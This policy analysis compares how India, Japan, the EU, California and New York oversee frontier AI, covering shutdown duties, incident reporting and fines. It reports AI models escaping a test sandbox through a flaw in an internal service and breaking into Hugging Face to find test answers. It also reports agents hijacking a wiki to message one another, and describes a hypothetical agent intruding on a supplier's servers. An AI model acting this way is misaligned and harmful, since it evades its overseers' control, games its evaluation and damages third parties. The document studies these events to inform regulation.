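The ministry set up the first body, the AI Governance and Economic Group, on April 13, 2026. The committee had suggested the government's principal scientific adviser as chair, but Ashwini Vaishnaw, the minister for electronics and information technology, got the job, according to the privacy association IAPP's *Notes from the Asia-Pacific region*. The adviser is a member, along with the chief economic adviser, several senior civil servants and a representative of the national security secretariat.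 Days later the government appointed the expert committee, with members from academic research, the technology industry and digital policy, according to News On AIR's *Govt constitutes technology and policy expert committee to support functioning of AIGEG* (2026).

A minister can more easily get other ministries to act than a scientific adviser can. But Vaishnaw's ministry is also responsible for promoting AI, so he must weigh growth against restraint. The committee had also proposed seats for sector regulators, but IAPP's list of members includes none.

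The Safety Institute has expertise but little authority. Vaishnaw has called it a "virtual network" of institutions, according to Zee Business' *India to take techno-legal path on AI, prioritise innovation over regulation*. The committee asked the government to fund the institute properly but did not propose giving it the power to demand access to a model. If a foreign developer refused to let the institute test how its agents respond to a stop command, the institute would have to rely on public information or what it could learn as an ordinary customer.

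### Reports without penalties, and rewards for safeguards

The committee wanted a national database of AI incidents, linked to smaller ones that sector regulators or other authorised bodies might run. Companies would report their own failures confidentially and without the threat of penalties. Officials would use the reports to work out which harms are common in India and which need new rules.

Companies are more likely to admit a mistake if the admission can't lead to a fine, and a reported near miss can help others avoid an accident. But the same reports are supposed to show whether India needs binding rules, so a developer that opposes them has a reason to keep quiet about an agent it couldn't stop. Officials might then see few incidents in the database and conclude that voluntary measures were working.

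India already has compulsory reporting for some of these cases. Since 2022, its computer emergency response team, CERT-In, has required organisations to report cybersecurity incidents within six hours and keep logs for 180 days. The committee noted that these directions cover AI systems built into cloud platforms, financial technology and critical infrastructure. An Indian company would probably have to report a break-in like the one at Hugging Face in July 2026. If an agent only destroyed its own operator's files, that might not count as a security incident.

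The committee knew that companies might ignore voluntary measures, so it suggested rewards:

- access to regulatory sandboxes, where companies can test products under controlled conditions with some legal immunity
- government certification, ratings or endorsements
- technical help and toolkits
- venture capital directed to responsible companies

It also expected pressure from public transparency reports, parliamentary hearings and rivals who report violations. India's approach is more explicit than Japan's about what a company gets in return, because Japan relies more on standing relationships between ministries and companies.

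The sandbox is the best of these ideas for oversight, because the committee wanted companies to publish what they tested, which safeguards they used and what risks they saw. A start-up might gladly publish that information in exchange for legal protection. OpenAI and Google have little need for Indian venture capital or a government toolkit, though a certificate might help them sell to Indian banks.

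The government has more influence over the developers it funds. In the first phase, it paid up to 25% of four start-ups' computing costs and took equity in return for 60% of that support. It could require a tested stop mechanism as a condition of this support, but the committee's examples of incentives don't include one.

### Building rules into the technology

Vaishnaw and the committee both favour a "techno-legal" approach, in which engineers build a legal requirement into a system so that the requirement is difficult or impossible to break. For example, a law might require a person's consent before a bank shares their financial records. A techno-legal system would release the records only after receiving a digital token showing that the person agreed, so officials wouldn't have to inspect every transfer.

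India's Data Empowerment and Protection Architecture works this way in finance, and the committee discussed a version for AI training. The ministry launched a handbook for that version on October 31, 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Govt rolls out data-sharing framework to boost AI training while protecting privacy* (2026). The committee acknowledged that the privacy technology can make models perform worse on some benchmarks and has little effect on what a model does after training.

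The idea is more promising for overseeing agents than the committee's examples suggest. The committee mentioned privacy, the labelling of AI-generated content and transparency in automated decisions, but a payment network could also refuse any large transfer by an agent unless a named person had signed it, and could let that person freeze the agent's remaining payments. India is well placed to try this because many people already use public digital systems such as UPI, its instant-payment network. The check would work even if the developer were abroad and uncooperative, because the agent would have to use the Indian network to move the money.

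The same check could not stop an agent that deletes files on a private server or attacks a company overseas, since neither action passes through a public network. Someone would also have to decide which actions need approval, and who may give it, before the check had a rule to enforce. The committee advised using techno-legal measures where there is already "a clear regulatory objective", and India had set no such objective for shutting down a frontier model.

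### Whether the principles survive without enforcement

The main criticism of this plan is that voluntary measures could leave People First with no practical effect. A company can endorse human control in a public statement, certify its own compliance, and still release an agent that nobody can stop quickly. Its competitors may then cut their own safeguards to keep up. The committee partly accepted this argument. It wrote that voluntary compliance was a "first step", after which "binding legal enforcement may be necessary", but it set no test for deciding when.

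Some Indian commentators have called for legislation. The trade publication exchange4media's *AI era may need a new rulebook* (2026) described "a growing policy gap" around issues such as model accountability, because the data protection act doesn't directly regulate AI systems. The Hindustan Times opinion article *The door is open* (September 2026) urged the government to legislate to shape AI safety.

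In December 2025 the junior minister Jitin Prasada told the upper house of parliament that the guidelines do not allow unrestricted deployment of high-risk AI, according to Lokmat Times' *India AI Governance Guidelines do not allow unrestricted deployment* (2025). He called the government's approach risk-based, evidence-led and proportional.

That is a fair reply for banks and stockbrokers, whose regulators can already punish them. The committee also allowed for extra obligations in sensitive uses. But guidelines without legal force can't restrict anything by themselves, so any restriction has to come from a law. The committee left risk classification for later, so the guidelines gave companies no list of high-risk systems. It is hard to tell what Prasada's assurance would prevent when a general-purpose agent is used in an ordinary office.

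### The turn towards a law

India has been willing to impose binding rules on companies when a harm is familiar and public. In early 2026 it required platforms such as X and Instagram to remove deepfakes within three hours of an order from a court or another competent authority, as exchange4media reported. It also defined AI-generated content in its information technology rules and proposed continuous labels for it. The three-hour rule establishes who can give an order and how quickly it must be obeyed, which the guidelines do not do for runaway agents.

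The government's view of a general AI law changed quickly. In the same December 2025 statement to parliament, it maintained that India did not need one at that stage. Aryan (2026) reported in *Govt body plans legal framework for AI companies* that by April the new governance group was preparing to advocate a unified legal framework for AI companies, including developers of large language models. Vaishnaw called for a new law in June, and Krishnan announced in July that drafting would begin.

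On October 8, Vaishnaw promised a consultation paper within a month, with safety as its most important subject. He went further on October 23, saying AI's risks had crossed a "threshold" that demanded legislation, according to Hindustan Times' *Govt to issue consultation paper on a new AI law* (2026). He also wanted human oversight to extend across AI systems and their uses, EconoTimes' *India Plans Public Consultation on AI Law in Coming Weeks* (2026) reported.

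This is a real change of position, but a smaller one than it first appears. In October 2025, Vaishnaw argued that AI "cannot be regulated simply by passing a law" but announced binding rules on deepfakes in the same speech, according to NDTV's *India will have deepfake regulations very soon* (2025). Prokerala's *Govt coming out with paper on AI regulations next month* (2026) reported that a year later he still wanted a "techno-legal solution" and expected industry to take primary responsibility for AI's risks. An Indian law could therefore leave companies to manage much of the risk and reserve penalties for a few serious failures.

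On December 6 the ministry attributed the consultation paper's delay to developments in advanced AI models, according to Hindustan Times' *MeitY cites developments in advanced AI models as consultation paper delayed* (2026). Until the government publishes its proposals, the 2025 guidelines remain its fullest account of how companies should keep AI under human control. Companies can still ignore them without penalty unless they break a law.

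## The case for binding duties and penalties

People who want binding duties mainly argue that even a careful developer will spend too little on human oversight, because the developer pays for the oversight while other people suffer much of the harm when it fails. Penalties can give the developer more reason to spend by making failures expensive for it too.

### Why a careful developer may still spend too little

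In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack and had switched off the filters that normally stop them from attacking other systems, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. The models ran in a sandbox, an isolated environment whose only link to the outside was an internal service that fetched software packages. They found a previously unknown flaw in that service, reached a machine with internet access, and broke into Hugging Face to look for the answers to their test. Hugging Face had to deal with an attack of more than 17,000 automated actions because of a test whose results OpenAI wanted.

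Economists call this an externality, a cost that falls on someone who had no part in the decision. Suppose better containment and a tested stop mechanism would cost a developer $30 million a year and prevent $100 million of expected harm, of which only $10 million would fall on the developer. Building them would leave society as a whole $70 million better off but the developer $20 million worse off. Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, made a similar point when he sued OpenAI over the incident in November. His office's *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) says the public "should not be forced to bear the cost of protecting themselves" from OpenAI's experiments.

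Lawsuits by victims can make the developer pay some of these costs. But a victim has to know whom to sue, and Hugging Face learned where the attack came from only because OpenAI traced it. A developer also can't pay for damage that exceeds its assets.

Competition makes the problem worse. If two developers have similar models and only one delays its release by a month to test how its agents respond to a stop command, some of its customers will move to the other and may not come back. If both delay, neither loses much. Each may prefer that both wait but still release early for fear that the other will. A duty that applies to both would solve this, so a developer could reasonably support a law requiring safeguards that it wouldn't adopt alone.

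This argument is weaker where customers reward safety, since a bank might pay extra for an agent it can reliably stop. It also depends on the law applying to competitors. New York's new law covers frontier models "developed, deployed, or operating" in the state, so a developer can't avoid it just by being headquartered elsewhere.

Even customers who want good oversight struggle to judge it. A buyer can find out in an afternoon how well a model writes code, but the ability to halt thousands of agents at once matters only in rare emergencies, and outsiders can't see whether it works. When KQED covered the break-in, OpenAI and Anthropic were the only frontier developers that had publicly disclosed containment failures. Their rivals may have had none or may not have reported them. Without a duty to report, a company can benefit from hiding a failure. European officials questioned OpenAI and Anthropic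 after they disclosed their incidents, and a company that hid a similar one would have avoided those questions.

Halting a model also costs the developer the most money when a halt is most needed. It is easy to promise to withdraw a dangerous model before the model exists. By the time its agents misbehave, it may be earning billions of dollars, and hospitals and banks may depend on it. Managers then have a strong motive to decide that the warning signs are ambiguous and that a patch will be enough. A law can set the duty in advance and let someone with no stake in the revenue order the halt.

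### When a fine is large enough to deter

In the simplest economic model of deterrence, which goes back to the economist Gary Becker's work in the 1960s, a fine deters a company when

p × F > S

Here p is the chance that the authorities detect and punish a violation, F is the fine, and S is the amount the company saves by not complying.

The EU's maximum fine for these models is 3% of annual revenue. For a developer with $20 billion in annual revenue, that would be $600 million, or about 11 days' revenue. California's maximum for one violation is $1 million, or about 26 minutes' revenue for the same developer.

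How much a developer saves by not complying depends on what the law requires. Leaving out the safeguards in the earlier example saves a net $20 million a year. Keeping a dangerous model on sale can save much more, because withdrawing it for two weeks would cost about $190 million if it brings in a quarter of the company's revenue.

| Fine | Chance of punishment needed to outweigh a $20 million saving | Chance needed to outweigh a $190 million saving |
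|---|---|---|
| $600 million | More than 3.3% | More than about 32% |
| $1 million | Even certain punishment is not enough | Even certain punishment is not enough |

If regulators catch and punish one violation in ten, the expected fine under the 3% rule is $60 million. That is enough to make the safeguards worth building, but not enough to make the company withdraw its model. Under the $1 million cap, the expected fine is $100,000, which is too small to make the safeguards worth building.

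The total penalty depends heavily on how a law counts violations. If a prosecutor could prove more than 20 separate violations, the capped fines would add up to more than the smaller saving. Fines can also accrue daily. Senators Brian Schatz and Mark Warner introduced a bill in September 2026 with penalties of up to $250,000 per violation per day, according to Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies*. At that rate, one violation that lasted a year could cost about $91 million.

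The model leaves out several things that matter to a real company, including the risk of being ordered to withdraw a product. If Europe supplied a fifth of this developer's revenue, losing that market would cost about $11 million a day, and the total loss would exceed the maximum fine in under two months. The developer might also lose customers who no longer trusted it, or have to compensate victims. Many companies also obey the law because their lawyers tell them to, without working out the odds of getting caught.

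These omissions mostly make binding law look weaker than it is. But customers and victims can also punish a company that ignores guidance, so only the power to order a withdrawal and the habit of obeying the law favour binding duties over guidance. In one respect the model makes the law look stronger than it is, because it treats the maximum fine as the likely one. Under Article 101 of the EU AI Act, the European Commission can fine a provider only for an intentional or negligent infringement, and 3% is the maximum.

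### What the enacted laws require

A fine can't deter conduct that the law doesn't cover. The table compares the main enacted laws on frontier models with SB 1047, the California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024.

| | EU AI Act (general-purpose models with systemic risk) | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | California SB 1047 (vetoed) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main threshold | Presumed above 10^25 operations of training compute | Above 10^26 operations, with the fullest duties for developers above $500 million in revenue | Same revenue threshold as California | Above 10^26 operations and $100 million in training compute |
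| Reporting an incident | Without undue delay | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is imminent danger to life | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Must the developer be able to shut down the model? | Not expressly | No | No | Yes, before training starts |
| Maximum fine | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 10% of the cost of training compute, then 30% |
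| Enforceable from | August 2, 2026 | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | Never |

The EU's duties are the broadest of those in force. Under the EU AI Act's *Article 55*, a provider must evaluate its model, including by attacking it to find weaknesses, and must assess and reduce systemic risks from developing, selling or using it. It must report serious incidents. The provider decides which measures to take. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission's AI Office published in July 2025, adds detail, and its safety chapter lists loss of control among the risks that signatories must assess. Companies can use the code to show that they comply with the Act, according to Houthoff's *AI Act*. Signing is voluntary, but a company that refuses is still bound by the Act's duties.

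These duties have applied since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for the first year. Since August 2, 2026, it has been able to evaluate models, restrict their access to the European market and issue fines, as Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, according to Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Constantin (2026) reported in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that the early requests asked, among other things, whether companies run models in environments the models cannot break out of.

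OpenAI and Anthropic had already voluntarily given the AI Office documents about their summer incidents. Officials judged these insufficient and sent both companies formal requests, according to Constantin. The power to do this is a small but real advantage over the Japanese and Indian systems, where officials who get an inadequate answer can only ask again. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that by December 6 the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies, which might open that month or in January. A spokesperson said it had so far "only sent requests for information".

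The investigations may fail on a point of law. The Act exempts "research, testing and development" of models not yet on the market, though the exemption doesn't cover real-world testing, as MLex (2026) explains. It is unclear whether the exemption covers a model that escapes from a laboratory test and attacks a real company. People familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risk during internal research, according to Stanciuc. Article 55 gives this view some support, since it covers risks from a model's development. But if the exemption applies, the EU's largest fines won't apply to the stage at which these models escaped.

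Incident reporting has also been slow to produce public evidence. OpenAI filed an incident report with the Commission about agents that took over a disused German wiki in the spring and used it to send each other messages. The Commission would not say when it received the report, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*, so outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI met the deadline.

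California's SB 53 requires less. Large developers must publish a safety framework and follow it, report on new models, protect whistleblowers and tell the state's emergency office about critical safety incidents. They must also regularly send that office their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, according to the law firm O'Melveny. Critical safety incidents include losing control of a model, but only if someone dies or is injured. A model that evades its developer's controls counts only if it does so outside testing and significantly raises the risk of a catastrophe, according to the legal site Regulatory Oversight (2025).

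Both gaps applied to the Hugging Face break-in, in which about 700 agents took part. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the emergency office, told a state hearing in August that the break-in "did not meet the threshold" for reporting, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. California's binding law on loss of control was in force, yet OpenAI could lawfully have told the state nothing about the break-in.

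Tyler Johnston, founder of the watchdog group Midas Project, said the law sets a low minimum standard. In Fortune (2026), he summarised its requirements as "basically just adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice", describe it honestly and stick to it. In February his group accused OpenAI of failing to meet even that standard when it released GPT-5.3-Codex. Bonta's office told Fortune only that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws.

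Bonta subpoenaed OpenAI in September in his investigation of the Hugging Face incident. He sued the company in November, alleging that it made deceptive safety claims and created a public nuisance, according to Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026). California could have sued on such grounds without any frontier AI law, so the suit is poor evidence that SB 53 deters anyone. By early December 2026, neither this lawsuit nor the EU's inquiries had led to a fine.

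New York's RAISE Act resembles SB 53 but has a shorter reporting deadline. Pozza, Scott and White report in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* that Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 and its final amendments in March 2026. The act creates an office in the state's financial regulator that can write further rules, so New York could correct a gap like California's without a new statute. According to the insurance publisher IRMI, incident reports must state whether the incident involved a developer's internal use of a model.

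The bill lost its requirement for third-party audits during the negotiations, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains that the amendment also cut the maximum fines, which had been $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Even the original $10 million fine would not have outweighed the $20 million saving in the earlier example.

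### The shutdown duty that California vetoed

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) would have gone much further by requiring a developer to be able to "promptly enact a full shutdown" before it began training a covered model. A full shutdown meant stopping the training, the model, and every copy or modified version that the developer controlled. The developer would have had to write down the conditions for a shutdown and, when carrying one out, consider whether it could disrupt critical infrastructure. An outside auditor would have checked compliance every year from 2026.

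These duties fit the economic argument well. The shutdown duty applied before a model had earned anything, when preparing to stop it is cheapest. An auditor could have inspected a capability that customers can't see. The shutdown duty also covered training and testing, the stage at which OpenAI's models later escaped. It might not have prevented the damage at Hugging Face, because OpenAI didn't realise that its own models were responsible until after the attack.

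The proposed penalties grew with the cost of the computing power used to train the model. If that cost was $1 billion, the developer could have faced a fine of $100 million for a first violation and $300 million for a later one. But these fines applied only when a violation caused harm or created an imminent threat to public safety. If a developer had merely failed to build a shutdown mechanism, the attorney general might only have been able to seek a court order requiring one.

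None of the duties for frontier models in the EU, California or New York includes a requirement for a stop function. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires one, but only for high-risk systems, meaning those used in listed sensitive areas or as safety parts of regulated products. The Commission can order a general-purpose model off the market, but the Act doesn't expressly require the provider to build and test a way to halt the model before such an order.

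KQED reported that Newsom objected that SB 1047 covered only the largest and most expensive models and could give the public "a false sense of security". His executive order of September 2026 has since reopened the question of a kill switch.

### Who wants binding duties

The AI researchers Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell publicly backed SB 1047. Scott Wiener, the California state senator who wrote SB 1047 and SB 53, told KQED that he still considers SB 53 strong but doesn't regard the work as finished. Three advocacy groups, Economic Security California Action, Encode and Secure AI Project, sponsored SB 53, according to the Legislature's analysis of the bill.

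Henna Virkkunen, the European Commission's executive vice-president for technology, has promised to enforce the AI Act because AI "must remain under human direction, oversight and control", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). Brando Benifei, who helped steer the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned about the Hugging Face break-in from a company blog post. He urged the AI Office to use its powers more actively, according to the Chinese business outlet Yicai.

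Anthropic endorsed SB 53 before it became law. Such support follows from the race argument, because a company that already publishes a safety framework loses little from a law that requires one, and it gains if its rivals have to meet the same requirement. For the same reason, its endorsement doesn't show that the required standard is high enough.

### Whether regulators know enough to write the rules

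A serious objection is that officials don't understand frontier AI well enough to write good duties. Newsom wrote in his veto message that any California law "must be based on empirical evidence and science", according to Crowell's *Gov. Newsom Vetoes AI Bill but Leaves the Door Open*. Even Ariel Herbert-Voss, OpenAI's first security hire, told KQED that it is very difficult to defend against models that hack their way through the infrastructure they run on. A badly designed duty could make companies spend money on the wrong safeguard while people assume the danger is under control.

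SB 53 is evidence for this objection. In 2025, legislators defined which incidents developers must report, and their definition did not cover one of the most important incidents of 2026.

One reply is to start with duties that give officials information. Brookings, a US think tank, describes SB 53 as structured transparency that builds the evidence for later regulation. This approach makes sense, but it only works if companies have to report the events that officials need to learn from. A rule requiring developers to report any escape from a test environment would not depend on a theory of how AI systems fail. It would also have given California the details of the Hugging Face break-in whether or not OpenAI chose to publish them.

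Another reply is to require a result and let engineers choose the method, as Japan's guidance does. Such a goal can be legally binding. SB 1047 required a developer to be able to stop its models but did not prescribe how. Regulators can also update parts of a law. The Commission can revise the 10^25 threshold as the technology develops, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing.

Officials who write guidance have the same gaps in their knowledge as those who write binding rules. Their mistakes do less damage because companies can ignore guidance, but this also lets companies ignore good advice.

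How much the objection matters depends on the duty. A regulator needs little special knowledge to ask for a drill and time how long a developer takes to stop every copy of a model it hosts. Deciding whether an ambiguous test result justifies pulling a popular model off the market is much harder, and the EU unit responsible for enforcement had only 36 people when its powers began, according to The Next Web. The law can at least get those people access to the model. When Anthropic was under pressure to let EU institutions examine Mythos, IAPP reported that a Commission spokesperson said the new powers would secure access if needed. The Commission would still need enough engineers to interpret what they found.

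## The case for guidance with law behind it: Japan's 2026 draft

Some scholars and officials want the state to rely mainly on guidance but hold in reserve the power to compel developers if guidance fails. A developer has more reason to listen to a request if officials could later turn it into an order. Japan moved towards this position in autumn 2026, when a government working group proposed that officials should first make recommendations to providers of advanced AI, then issue orders, and punish providers that disobey.

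### The enforcement pyramid

The best-known version of the idea comes from *Responsive Regulation* (1992) by Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite. They drew a regulator's options as a pyramid. Persuasion is at the broad base because it should settle most cases. Above it come warning letters, civil penalties, criminal penalties, suspension of the company's licence and finally revocation. The regulator starts at the base, moves up when a company won't cooperate, and comes back down when it does.

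Ayres and Braithwaite thought companies act from mixed motives. If a regulator fines a well-meaning company for an honest mistake, the company may learn to tell officials as little as possible. But a calculating company will take advantage of a regulator that can only persuade. Officials usually can't tell in advance which kind of company they are dealing with, so they ask for compliance first and judge the company by its response.

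The threat of closer supervision can be enough without any fine. Suppose a developer could save $20 million by leaving out safeguards for a year. If officials notice, they will watch it closely from then on, which will cost the developer an extra $3 million a year. If the developer values each year at nine-tenths of the year before, the future cost is

0.9 × $3 million + 0.9² × $3 million + … = $27 million

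That is more than the company would save by leaving out the safeguards, so it does better to cooperate. But if officials have only a 50% chance of noticing, the expected cost falls to $13.5 million, which is less than the company would save. The pyramid therefore depends on officials finding out what companies do.

It also needs a severe sanction as a last resort and milder ones that can be used before it. Ayres and Braithwaite argued that regulators can rely more on persuasion when they have more severe sanctions available. A regulator that can only impose small fines can't deter a rich company, and one that can only close the company down can't credibly threaten to do so over a late report.

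### When companies follow through

Jodi Short and Michael Toffel tested part of this reasoning in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (2010). They studied US industrial facilities subject to the federal Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003. The Environmental Protection Agency offered lower penalties to companies that looked for, disclosed and corrected their own violations. Short and Toffel wanted to know when facilities that committed to regulate themselves this way actually improved.

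Facilities were more likely to follow through when regulators were watching them and their competitors closely, and when they had made the commitment without an explicit threat of sanctions. Facilities with a history of poor compliance were significantly less likely to follow through. Short and Toffel concluded that self-regulation can be useful but can't replace ordinary enforcement.

This supports the pyramid's use of inspections more than its use of threats. It suggests that a government with a reserve power should inspect companies often but rarely threaten them, and that officials shouldn't spend long trying to persuade a company with a bad record.

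The comparison with AI is loose, though. These factories already had binding pollution limits and inspectors knew how to measure their emissions, but nobody has an equally settled way to measure whether a developer can control its agents. The study is also observational, so the facilities that made commitments may have differed from the others in ways that are hard to measure.

### Why Japan reopened its law

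Japan's Cabinet Office convened its working group on October 28, 2026, less than 14 months after the AI Promotion Act took full effect. 日本時事新聞's *AI法見直し、高性能AIに安全確保の義務と罰則付き命令を検討 政府の作業部会が素案* (2026), a news report on the first two meetings, describes a group of seven chaired by University of Tokyo professor George Shishido. The other members were two professors, two lawyers, the head of the AI company ABEJA and a representative of Keidanren, the main business federation. Their task was to review the Act because of growing concern that advanced AI could endanger people's lives through misuse or unexpected behavior.

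Much of the first discussion was about Article 16, which lets the government collect information and offer advice. Members said that this voluntary arrangement worked in some areas but not in others, and that some disclosure might now need to be compulsory. They also pointed out that the article deals with cases in which someone's rights have already been harmed. It was unclear whether officials could use it to ask for a report while harm was only a possibility.

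According to 日本時事新聞, the group's November 18 draft went further, recording that the government had carried out inquiries under Article 16 and that some businesses had not cooperated. It doesn't name the businesses or describe the inquiries.

This is the most direct official evidence so far that Japan's reliance on cooperation has failed in practice. It is hard to know how much weight to give it, because one refusal by a major frontier developer would matter much more than several small companies ignoring a questionnaire. But the working group had some experience to go on, whereas the AI Strategy Council had offered no data when it chose the voluntary approach.

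Members also noted that Japan's sector laws barely regulate the development and testing of models. The draft cited the duties that California and the EU already place on developers.

According to a Kyodo report relayed by the Chinese technology site IT之家, the aim is to be able to act against malicious companies that refuse to consult with the government. This is close to Ayres and Braithwaite's reasoning, because officials would still expect to settle most problems by talking and would compel only companies that won't talk.

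### Which systems and which risks

At the second meeting, on November 11, the Cabinet Office secretariat proposed keeping new law to a small part of the field. It divided AI by performance and by type of risk:

| | Specified risks | Other risks |
|---|---|---|
| AI above a set level of performance | Strong need for binding law | Existing laws and guidance |
| Other AI | Existing laws and guidance | Existing laws and guidance |

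An advanced model helping someone attack a power company's network belongs in the top left. If the same model gives biased advice about job applicants, existing law and guidance apply. The police would handle a criminal who uses a small, weak model to write fraudulent emails.

The November 18 draft described the specified risks as serious social disruption caused by AI behaving unexpectedly or by misuse, such as cyberattacks or terrorism with biological, chemical or nuclear weapons. The group rejected an AI law covering every risk. It also opposed regulating the development or use of AI as such, and saw no need to change the national policy of promoting both.

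The group hasn't settled how capable a model must be to fall under the law. The EU and California go by the amount of computation used in training, but members pointed out that training a model to a given level of ability will take less computation over time. If the amount halved every year, a model that takes 10^26 operations today would take only 10^25 in a little over three years, and a fixed threshold would miss models as dangerous as those it once caught. Members therefore wanted some measurement of what a model can do. This would track the danger more closely, but companies would find it harder to predict whether the law applied to them, and members worried that this uncertainty would make companies hold back.

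The secretariat also separated companies that provide AI services from those that use them, and gave priority to the providers. A foreign provider would be covered if enough people in Japan used its service. When a company builds another developer's AI into its own products, the group thought the original provider should normally take the safety measures. It was wary of placing the same duties on the second company if the law already secures the model's safety.

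### One agent, followed through the proposed steps

To see how the proposal might work, suppose a Japanese delivery company runs an agent on a model from the American developer with a sales office in Tokyo. The agent strays from a test task into a supplier's live servers and starts changing files, and the delivery company can't find a quick way to stop it.

The developer would probably be covered if its model is capable enough and has enough Japanese users. The delivery company would not be, because it only uses the model. Kyodo, as relayed by IT之家, reported that the bill's outline exempts users from punishment.

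The developer would already have a legal duty to take measures against the specified risks. According to Kyodo, the outline requires those measures to make the AI refuse requests for help with cyberattacks or biological weapons and to prevent it from unexpectedly entering other companies' servers. The agent has just done the latter. A single failure wouldn't prove that the measures were inadequate, and even if they were, officials couldn't yet punish the developer.

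The developer would have to report the incident if the harm was serious, but the November 18 draft doesn't define "serious". An afternoon of lost delivery records might not qualify. The developer may not even know about the incident, since the people who noticed it work for the delivery company and its supplier.

The government could also demand information. The group considered it essential that officials can collect it quickly, both after serious harm and when serious harm seems likely. A developer that refused could then face a penalty. This is the largest practical change from Article 16, under which refusal carries no penalty.

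If the developer handed over records showing that customers had no reliable way to revoke an agent's access, officials could recommend that it provide one. If the developer agreed, the matter would end without a penalty.

Under the outline Kyodo reported, if the developer ignored the recommendation, the government could order it to act and could punish it for disobeying the order. The earlier draft of November 18 was less clear about this sequence. One passage described penalties for not following a recommendation, but the draft's list of provisions mentioned only reporting duties and orders.

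Someone has to stop the agent in the meantime, but none of the reported steps would do that. The outline covers unexpected AI behaviour, but accounts of the outline and of the November 18 draft don't mention a duty of human oversight, a required stop function or an express power to order a halt. Officials might be able to use their general power over safety measures to order a provider to suspend a model, depending on the wording of the bill. At the first meeting, members raised emergency orders for cases where public safety was at stake, but these don't appear among the five items the group later listed for the law: safety measures, reporting, recommendations and orders, penalties, and a larger role for Japan's AI safety institute.

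An emergency order would work best against a fault that affects many customers, because the provider could withdraw the model after the first few incidents and prevent the rest. The recommendation would be more useful for a single fast-moving agent, if officials made it before the accident and asked for a tested way to cut off access.

### Punishing disobedience

The government's AI strategy panel outlined the bill on November 27. Jiji Press' *Japan to Revise AI Law to Introduce Penalties* (2026) reported that providers of advanced AI services would have to take measures to prevent cyberattacks, a requirement apparently aimed at OpenAI and Anthropic. The longer version that Tuoi Tre News (2026) carried under the same title adds a duty to report serious incidents and a power to punish companies that disobey orders. The government had yet to finish the bill or submit it to the Diet.

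The November 18 draft calls for indirect penalties, which punish companies for defying officials rather than for the unsafe conduct itself. The group had some reason to prefer this, because "take measures to ensure safety" is so vague that a company could break the duty while honestly believing it had done enough. With a recommendation, officials tell the company what they think is missing and give it a chance to fix it. Indirect penalties would also give careful companies less reason to hesitate over AI.

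But an indirect penalty gives a company little reason to act before officials investigate. Suppose a developer saves a net $20 million a year by leaving out safeguards, and officials have a one-in-ten chance each year of finding the gap. They would take ten years on average, and by then the developer would have saved about $200 million. It could then accept the recommendation and pay no fine. Raising the fine to $1 billion would make no difference, because the developer never disobeys an order. Better inspections would help much more, because officials would find the gap sooner. An accident could also lead to lawsuits or lost customers, whether or not officials had found the gap.

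Japan has had a similar problem with personal data. Under its privacy law, a business that breaks the rules can generally avoid punishment by stopping when the regulator tells it to. In April 2026 the cabinet submitted a bill to fine businesses that repeatedly commit serious violations, according to Jiji Press' *Japan to Fine Repeat Personal Info Rule Violators* (2026). The AI bill could likewise make a second serious failure punishable without another round of recommendations. Members of the working group mentioned direct penalties on October 28, but the draft rejected the idea three weeks later.

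The size of the penalties is uncertain. *Japan Gives Its AI Law Teeth* (Faisal, 2026) reported fines of up to ¥100 million (about $628,000), prison terms of up to a year for individuals, on-site inspections and the public naming of companies that don't comply. Neither the Jiji reports nor Kyodo's account gives these details, and the November 18 draft had no maximum fine. The numbers are believable, since the privacy law already allows fines of up to ¥100 million for companies and prison terms of up to a year for individuals for disobeying the regulator's orders. But they could easily change before the bill is finished.

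If the figure for the fine is correct, a developer with $20 billion in annual revenue would take in that much in about 17 minutes. A prison term might worry executives more, because they would have to serve it themselves, but it would matter less to managers in California who never need to visit Japan.

The inspections could matter more than either. Faisal wrote that Japan's AI safety institute would carry out technical assessments and judge whether a company's safeguards were adequate. If that survives in the bill, officials could ask a provider to demonstrate that it can cut off a misbehaving agent, rather than rely on its written assurance. Short and Toffel's results also suggest that close observation keeps companies to their word. The institute would need enough skilled staff and would have to visit providers before anything went wrong.

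The Japanese outline seems to lack the strongest sanction, at the top of the enforcement pyramid. No report of it mentions a power like the European Commission's to restrict a model's access to the market. A provider that paid ¥100 million for disobeying an order might keep selling the same model in Japan, unless the government could penalise it again for each new refusal.

### What the companies told the group

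On November 11 the working group heard from NTT, Sakana AI, SB Intuitions, Anthropic Japan, Google and OpenAI Japan. Sakana AI and OpenAI kept their written submissions private.

Anthropic Japan argued that voluntary efforts by developers are "insufficient". It supported clear rules and government supervision, but only for developers of the most advanced models. It accepted binding duties to report serious incidents and to produce a risk report every six months. It also wanted countries to recognise one another's requirements, so that a developer could evaluate a model once and write one report for all of them. That would avoid much duplicated work, but Japan would rely on tests that another country may have designed around its own concerns.

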